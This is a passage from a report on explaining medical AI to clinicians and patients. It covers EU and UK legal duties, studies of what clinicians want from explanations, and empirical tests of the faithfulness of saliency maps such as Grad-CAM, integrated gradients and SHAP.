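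Patients have a right to an explanation only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An emergency department might say that the software ranked the patient as less urgent because of a normal pulse and blood pressure, and that a nurse reviewed the ranking. It would not have to describe the model's internal computation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. A triage patient would need enough detail to notice, for example, that someone had entered the wrong blood pressure.

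The date the right takes effect is also uncertain in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change it. But they postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so a patient might struggle to enforce the right before then.

#### The Court of Justice on automated decisions

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thinks this refers mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

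The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computational step would not suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

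The ruling requires more than Article 13 clearly does, because it concerns why a system produced a particular person's result. The phrase "actually applied" also implies that the explanation should be faithful, so a plausible account of how such systems usually work would not be enough.

This right has limited reach in medicine, however, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not apply when a radiologist reads the X-ray and makes the diagnosis, at least if the review is genuine. The Court had held earlier, in *SCHUFA* (2023), that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it. A patient might use that argument against a hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score, but both rulings concerned credit checks.

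The Court's suggestion also suits some kinds of data better than others. A credit agency can say that a higher income would have changed the result, and a triage system could report the same about a different pulse rate. For an imaging model, the explanation could be that the score falls when someone digitally removes a patch of the X-ray, but few patients could use that to challenge a diagnosis.

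### The new timetable and the dispute over device law

Legislators amended the AI Act before its main duties for high-risk systems took effect. The EU published the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text. For medical devices that are high-risk because they need a notified body, Articles 13 and 14 and the technical documentation duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For Annex III systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

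The delay will have lasting effects for some products because the Act will cover a system already on the market on its starting date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer could sell a chest X-ray model in July 2028 and never have to meet Article 13 for it, unless the design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This deadline could apply to many older devices if regulators treat public hospitals as public authorities.

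The regulation also allows the Commission to limit duties that duplicate device law, including those in Articles 9 to 15, where device law gives equivalent or better protection and overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify any such limits by 2 August 2027. The case for limiting the risk management duties looks fairly strong, since the MDR already requires manufacturers to manage risk. The case is weaker for Article 14, because the MDR has no explicit duty on automation bias or on interpreting AI outputs.

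The trade association MedTech Europe wants a larger change that would let manufacturers meet any AI requirements through device law alone. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the MDR is already rigorous, and that adding the AI Act's requirements creates complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising standards. The European Parliament supported the change, but the member states did not, and the July regulation kept medical devices under the Act. It did move machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act too demanding, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

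The dispute has moved to a reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing reports that the proposal would make the device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned against this change on 30 September 2026, as EU health ministers began a meeting. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it accused supporters of calling for AI testing while deleting the AI rules. Both sides have a commercial interest, since manufacturers pay for the assessments and some TÜV companies carry them out.

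The effect on explanation duties depends on what legislators would write into device law to replace Articles 13 and 14. The law firm Steptoe notes that, for machinery, the Commission must write the relevant AI Act requirements into the machinery rules. Manufacturers of medical devices might face similar duties under device law if the Commission did the same there, but the explicit duties on interpretation and automation bias would disappear if it relied on the MDR as it stands.

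### Britain's "Glass Box" project

Britain is outside both EU regimes, although Northern Ireland still follows EU device rules. In October 2022, Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published a plan to reform the regulation of software and AI. One part, Project Glass Box, covered interpretability. The MHRA worried that device requirements took too little account of whether people could interpret an AI model, and of how that affected safety and effectiveness.

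The agency's best-known later publication on the subject is the set of transparency principles it issued with the American and Canadian regulators. These principles are guidance, so they did not turn the concern behind Glass Box into a legal duty. The Court of Justice's ruling on automated decisions does not bind British courts either, because it came after Britain had left the EU.

### What makers of CE-marked products disclose

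A CE mark does not guarantee that the public can find basic information about an AI product. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr and colleagues (2024) examined 14 CE-marked radiology products in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. They searched the companies' websites, scientific publications and the European device database for answers to 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and limits on use. Each answer scored one point if fully available, half a point if partly available and nothing if missing.

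The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data was often missing, and the companies rarely warned about particular patient groups or medical settings. Someone relying on public sources to choose a product would therefore often not know whether its developers had tested it on patients like their own.

The study measured public disclosure, so the companies may have given much more information to notified bodies and hospitals. Article 13 will require manufacturers to give deployers some of the missing information, but it does not require them to publish it. A patient or an outside researcher could still be unable to find out how well an X-ray model detects an untreated collapsed lung.

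## What clinicians say they need from an explanation

Clinicians seem to care more than regulators about why a model gave a particular output. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes workshops and a pilot study in which clinicians found explanations of individual cases helpful, particularly when the explanations fit their clinical knowledge. Regulators showed little interest in how the model reached a specific decision and mainly wanted to be sure that clinicians could use the explanations safely.

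Most of the detailed evidence on what clinicians want comes from interview and questionnaire studies of 10 to 40 people. Much of it concerns alerts based on patient records, so it may not fully apply to software that reads X-rays.

### Early interviews

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, while the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. Both groups saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had produced the output so they could compare those variables with their own reasoning.

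The study may overstate how much clinicians want reasons. The interviewers asked directly whether it would help to see the measurements that had most influenced the model, and few people would say no. The model also contradicted the clinician in both scenarios, and *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that clinicians find explanation particularly important in such cases.

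Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural-network assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "point of view", as they might want to know whether a colleague tends to grade borderline tumours severely. The team later wrote training materials for the assistant's users, and reports in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that writing them changed its understanding of what users needed.

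*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used an AI system in their daily work. Their 285-bed community hospital in the United States had been using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect sepsis for at least six months. None of the 20 fully understood the model. Some wrongly assumed that it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians did not think that understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. TREWS could show which inputs mattered most, but they had little time to look. They had come to trust it by watching it work, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how its developers had tested it.

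The Toronto and TREWS results probably differ more because of the task and the method than because of the clinicians. TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so its users had something to check at the bedside. The Toronto clinicians were imagining an alarm with no visible cause. Henry and colleagues also interviewed only users of a successful system, so they would have missed anyone who had given up on a tool because it seemed opaque.

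### Comparisons of explanation formats

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to rate explanations of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each saw ten real cases, with the patient's data and three explanations:

- SHAP, an attribution method, ranked the patient's data by how strongly each item pushed the prediction towards hospital or home.
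- AraucanaXAI, which some of the team had developed, built a small decision tree that imitated the model on similar patients. Clinicians can read the tree as a set of if-then rules.
- A Bayesian network, a model of the probabilistic links between variables, made its own prediction and served as its own explanation.

The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 for how easy it was to understand and how much it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked, spending an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree.

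The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their cases. The emergency specialists were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. One of them said the trees resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors carry in their heads. Specialty may affect preference, but five people per specialty are too few to tell. The team paired clinicians from different specialties to rate the same cases, and no pair reached even moderate agreement. Their differences could reflect either specialty or personal taste.

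Attribution also came first in a larger comparison. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and doctors at two American academic health systems. The model being explained predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, participants saw an attribution, a rule and a counterfactual, which shows how the patient's data would have to differ to change the prediction. They rated their agreement with three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

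| Format | "It increased my trust in the model" | "It increased my understanding of the model" | "I understood the explanation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The differences are small, and even attribution averaged below "agree somewhat" on every statement. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important inputs, and 18 wanted more than one format together. Doctors considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses' work follows fixed protocols more closely.

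Clinicians in Zurich were less impressed by attribution. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed the design of a tool that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a haemorrhage. They surveyed 95 intensive care clinicians, ran a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and held 11 interviews. The developers had added charts of Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, because they believed clinicians must understand what the model is doing. One senior doctor accepted the chart of risk factors recorded at admission, but said of the chart showing how contributions changed over time, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know what staff had done on a day when the risk was high, and whether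 the patient later developed the condition.

These results are compatible, because someone can prefer attribution to a counterfactual without needing either. The settings also differed. Brown and colleagues asked people to rate formats in an unhurried survey that showed five to seven inputs at a time, while the Zurich doctors were considering a crowded display for a ward where they might have only minutes to act.

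### Language models and references

A language model can give reasons and cite sources, and doctors who use one often want to check those sources. *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (2025) reports a survey of doctors from 13 specialist hospitals about the limits of medical language models. Incorrect answers were the most common complaint (48.5%), followed by failure to follow instructions (42.2%) and inability to provide accurate references (39.4%). An accurate reference lets a doctor check a claim without knowing how the model produced it.

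In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically made their own diagnosis first and then used a language model as a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This is how the trainee intends to use the model, but its advice may affect them differently.

### Six kinds of information clinicians want

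Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They showed them a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, and counted how many participants raised each point. Together with the other studies, their results suggest that clinicians want to know about:

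- Known limits and failure cases. The Toronto clinicians would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it performed poorly, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 doctors in 2024, and according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, more than 90% wanted validation information, including how developers manage bias.
- Performance on patients like this one. An emergency doctor who used TREWS wanted to know whether the patients in its validation study resembled their own. Nine of the 14 Australians said that evidence of a tool's value would influence their trust, and one wanted that evidence to come from a similar hospital.
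- The patient data behind the output. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. A clinician asked to see what the model had seen in the video, even though its prediction matched the clinicians' own conclusion. The developers' idea was to mark the clips with a higher predicted risk, so that clinicians could watch them again and judge for themselves.
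- Uncertainty. Some Toronto clinicians suggested that a system should report only the predictions it was very sure of, because they worried about alarm fatigue. Six of the Australians wanted to see how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased.
- Agreement with medical knowledge. Twelve of the Australians linked their trust to whether the tool agreed with their own thinking. A Zurich doctor accepted severity grades as risk factors because research had established the connection, but suspected that a link with white blood cell counts was a random correlation.
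- What to do next. Ten of the Australians wanted data they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, rather than routine figures such as length of stay. One nurse wanted an alert to point to sepsis instead of just reporting a temperature or heart rate.

Test results can cover a model's limits, performance and uncertainty, and FDA already recommends showing users much of this information. But identifying which patient data influenced a neural network's output would require a faithful attribution method.

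Advice on what to do next requires causal information, which a predictive model may not capture. The Zurich model had learned only correlations. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that a clinician could change a kidney measurement in the tool, see the risk score fall, and wrongly conclude that treating the kidneys would protect the brain.

Checking an explanation against medical knowledge tests whether it is plausible, not whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and could lead clinicians to reject a real discovery. Another Zurich doctor said that an unfamiliar marker was hard to trust but would be valuable if the model turned out to be right.

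### Few clinicians ask about internal computation

One of the ten Toronto clinicians mentioned wanting the model's equation and weights, but added that these would not help if they were too detailed. Another wanted to understand how the model made predictions to give feedback on false alarms, which is closer to a developer's reason for asking. Some TREWS users were curious about the machine learning, but one thought knowing that the tool used it would be "more than enough" for clinicians. Rahman and colleagues list no request for a model's internal workings among the Australians' views on explanation, trust and design. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* and found that health professionals mostly emphasised explanations of individual outputs, such as which inputs mattered.

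In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the acute care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. They could agree with this without wanting an account of the model's computation. An emergency doctor in the same study said that a neural network "needs to at least make logical sense", which is a request for a plausible output. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reproduces a questionnaire that avoids this ambiguity because it has separate questions about the reasons for an individual recommendation, the patient's features that contributed to it and "the mathematics" behind it.

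None of these researchers showed clinicians a circuit or a learned feature, so we cannot tell from their results whether clinicians would value mechanistic findings. A radiologist with no interest in circuits might still want to know that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains. The radiologist would see this as a known limitation of the product, regardless of how the developer discovered it.

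### Liking an explanation and deciding well

The participants in these studies were often unusually open to AI. Most of the Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning in medicine, and Rahman and colleagues began recruiting among their current and former collaborators. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. The TREWS interviews are consistent with this, but the Australian participants had seen only a prototype and were predicting how their needs would change.

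Several studies also included no wrong predictions for clinicians to reject. Rahman and colleagues used only accurate alerts. They showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations for the same alert, and the disagreement did not trouble participants much as long as the alert was accurate. Brown and colleagues used only patients whom an expert considered high-risk, so greater trust in the model's warnings was appropriate. Neither study can show whether an explanation would help a clinician recognise a false alarm.

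Half the predictions in Bergomi and colleagues' study were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be, but they agreed with 86% of all the predictions on average. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted an average of at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Some of these may have been borderline cases, because "wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. The clinicians also saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, and nobody judged the cases without explanations. The study therefore cannot show that the explanations led clinicians to accept wrong predictions, but their favourable ratings of SHAP clearly did not mean that they could spot the model's errors.

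*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2022) found that health professionals generally regarded explanations as good for safety and trust. For a significant number of them, however, the explanations had negative effects linked to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Doctors' satisfaction with a language model's answer is also a poor guide to the quality of its citations. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, doctors rated 100 answers to real clinical questions, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited. Citations can even make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors resisted 92% of wrong advice that had no supporting citation, but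 only 35% of wrong advice that had one.

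## Tests of saliency maps against the model and against radiologists

Researchers have tested saliency maps for faithfulness to the model, by altering the model or the image, and for plausibility, by comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines of disease. A map can match the outlines well and still misrepresent the model, yet some recent papers report only that comparison. High ratings like those the Pavia clinicians gave SHAP do not show faithfulness either.

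### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers each produce a stack of activation maps. An activation map is a small grid of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, where the patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects but still have a position. The steps are:

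1. Run the image through the network and keep the activation maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class, such as "pneumothorax", and calculate the gradient of its score y for every number in those maps. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
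5. Replace negative totals with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

The weight of map k is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), where Z is the number of cells. The finished grid is L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose the layer has only two maps of two by two cells, with these made-up values:

| Cell | A₁ | Gradient for A₁ | A₂ | Gradient for A₂ | Weighted sum | Final value |
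|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.4 | 8 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

The gradients for A₁ average 0.5 and those for A₂ average −0.25. The top right cell therefore gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The top left corner of the heatmap would be red, the top right faintly coloured and the bottom half blank.

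The blank half is misleading here because the pattern in A₂ counted against the diagnosis. A reader cannot distinguish evidence against a pneumothorax from a region that had no effect. The map is also coarser than the smooth colours on the enlarged version suggest. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells.

Averaging the gradients is a simplification too, since it treats a pattern as equally influential wherever it appears. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes a variant called HiResCAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead. In the example, this would change the map for the same model and image, raising the top left cell from 2.0 to 3.2 and lowering the top right from 0.5 to 0.2.

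### Integrated gradients and SHAP

Integrated gradients shows how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a baseline, often an all-black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines a pixel's attribution as its change in brightness from the baseline, multiplied by the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image. The attributions add up to the difference in output, a property called completeness. The method averages gradients along the path because the gradient at the image itself can be zero even for an input that raised the output. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input is irrelevant. But the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the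 attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is zero even if it affects the output. This is a drawback when the finding is a collapsed lung, because the escaped air looks dark.

SHAP shows how much the model's expected output changes, on average, when each input becomes known. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a sepsis model gives an average risk of 10%. Knowing only a patient's lactate level would raise it to 30%, knowing only their blood pressure would raise it to 20%, and knowing both would raise it to 60%. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Blood pressure adds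 10 or 30, so its value is 20. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients. It often treats the inputs as independent, which can create impossible patients, such as a newborn with an adult's weight.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley method can disagree even about a function simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, while the Shapley method gives each input half. The researchers concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". A device maker could truthfully describe either result as showing what influenced the output.

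### Scrambling the model

If a saliency map describes what a model has learned, destroying what the model has learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back. They used Inception v3, trained on everyday photographs, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

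Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. In the integrated gradients maps, the shape of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, so a viewer could easily have taken the picture for a valid explanation, even though the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class no longer matched the original.

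Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. In their medical comparison, an explanation that stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Guided backpropagation may have failed the randomisation test partly because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing the test does not show that a map is accurate, since a map can change when the model's weights change and still mark the wrong part of the image.

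### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays and also tested how well maps located abnormalities and how consistent they were between separately trained models. All eight methods failed at least one test. They were also worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained specifically for that task, and most were less consistent. Inconsistent maps may still be faithful, because two equally accurate models may rely on different cues. The location results give firmer support for recommending that developers who want a device to show where disease is train it to do so.

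Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with human radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the comparison covered ten conditions, including lung lesions and enlarged hearts, and every method did worse than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for small or complex-shaped abnormalities. Its maps also tended to be more accurate when the model was more confident, so clinicians would get the poorest maps in doubtful cases, where they most wanted help. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded saliency maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

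All these comparisons with outlines measure plausibility. If the pneumothorax model relies on the chest drain, a faithful map would score badly wherever the drain lies outside the radiologist's outline. An unfaithful map that always highlighted the top of the lung could score well. A low score may therefore mean that the map is wrong about the model, or that the map is right and the model is using the wrong evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from axioms partly because they could find no empirical test that separated these errors. A high score is also ambiguous, because the tip of a drain often lies in the same space as the escaped air, and a map that correctly highlights the drain could then overlap with the outline.

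Developers still report overlap and plausibility as evidence for their maps. *PulmoX-Net* describes a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its Grad-CAM maps, judged that 95% corresponded at least partly with the expected abnormality, and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images the network had classified correctly, so the review could not show what the maps look like when the network is wrong. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 0.72 is a close match. This is good evidence that the maps find tumours, but it doesn't establish that the marked pixels produced the output.

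### Removing parts of the image

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly with a deletion test. They remove patches of the image in the order the map ranks them and record how fast the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, removing the top-ranked patches should lower confidence the most.

The difficulty is choosing what to substitute for a missing patch. Poolpol and colleagues trained a classifier to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, using 792 samples for training and 116 for testing. Its accuracy was only 57%, though it was better at recognising malignant cases. The classifier was a transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and calculates attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others. The team tried painting patches black, white or the darkest value in the scan, as well as attention masking, which excludes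 a patch from the network's calculations. The figures below are areas under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

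With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and the team thinks such unnatural patches disrupt the model wherever they appear. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat a random order. A manufacturer that reported a deletion score without saying how it removed the patches would omit a detail that could decide the result.

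The maps' appearance did not reliably predict these scores. Every class-specific method highlighted the lesion on a malignant scan, yet Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored very differently across the test set. On a scan with no lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout produced noticeably different maps, although their overall scores were almost identical. A good deletion score therefore does not identify one map as the correct explanation.

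Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making a separate map for each class. Averaging its maps over the three classes worsened its score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random result. Plain attention maps are not specific to a class, so they cannot show why a model chose "malignant" over "benign".

### Maps for vision-language models

Developers often present the attention weights of a vision-language model, which writes answers to questions about an image, as a heatmap. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such maps on chest X-rays by covering each patch of the image in turn and measuring how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They checked whether the patches with the most attention were also the ones that affected this preference most.

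For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect ranged from −0.05 to −0.17, and for the general model Qwen3-VL it was −0.12. Patches with more attention were, if anything, slightly less important. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the text, so it hardly used the image and a map would have little to explain. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. These results suggest that attention reveals almost nothing about which patches matter to these models.

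The comparison with radiologists' markings is harder to interpret. On 637 X-rays, the base MedGemma model's attention overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes (0.037) than with boxes placed at random far from them (0.052). Sadanandan and Behzadan also applied Grad-CAM to two conventional X-ray classifiers and found that its maps matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than chance. However, one classifier's map had only 20.9% of its weight inside the outlines, no more than the best map from a vision-language model (21.4%). The patch-covering experiment is the main evidence against the attention maps.

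Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, made overlap with a radiologist's box a test of a map's faithfulness to the model. They asked six models whether particular findings were present in X-rays and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then used an image generator to remove the finding from inside the box and, separately, to edit the image outside it. They kept only the cases where the first edit changed the model's answer and the second did not. This gave them experimental evidence that the boxed region determined the answer in the remaining 3,940 samples, so a faithful map should mark that region.

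None of the 11 existing methods did this reliably. On one dataset, the best of them reached an average IoU of 39% when the models answered directly, but only by marking almost everything, which covered 99.9% of the boxed area but put 61% of the marked area outside the boxes. Grad-CAM reached 34%. On another dataset with much smaller boxes, Grad-CAM reached 9%, and the best existing method, which hides patches of the image in turn, reached 14%. Tuning the threshold for turning a map into a box helped several methods, but they still scored well below the team's own method, MedFocus.

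MedFocus masks anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. It scored 54% on the first dataset and 15% on the second. The same team designed the benchmark and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The filtering also removed nearly all the questions for some models, leaving 2.3% for one version of Qwen. More importantly, the filtering kept only cases where the model used the same region as the radiologist, so the benchmark cannot test how well any method detects a model's reliance on a chest drain or a letter in the corner of the image.

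### Using maps to find shortcuts

Saliency maps have nevertheless been most useful for exposing shortcuts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The team examined multiple models that others had recently proposed as detection tools, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked.

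In much of the training data, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the label. The saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the text markers that radiographers add to a film. The team also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse, to see which features changed. Performance dropped on X-rays from other hospitals.

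The maps worked well in this case because a text marker is irrelevant to pneumonia and sits far from the lungs. A shortcut inside the lungs would have been harder to recognise, because a map gives only a location. A deletion test cannot show whether the model responded to the edge of a collapsed lung, a drain or the brightness of one hospital's images, because covering the highlighted area removes all three.

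Generated images can show which property of an image affects a classifier's output, as well as where that property appears. In a later audit, DeGrave, Lee and other colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They used a generative model to alter each skin image until its classification changed, and asked dermatologists to describe the medically meaningful differences between the versions. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heatmap probably wouldn't have revealed the effect of colour balance, which is a property of the whole image. However, a generative model may change several properties together, and someone then has to work out which one mattered.

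### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Better engineering might improve some of these methods, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to integrated gradients and SHAP in general. They considered someone who must decide from an input's attribution alone how the model responds when that input changes, such as whether the output depends on the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

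The theorem has conditions on the method, the input and the model:

- The method must be complete, so that its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It must also be linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The input must be able to vary beyond the range of changes in question, and the baseline must include values outside that range.
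- The model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

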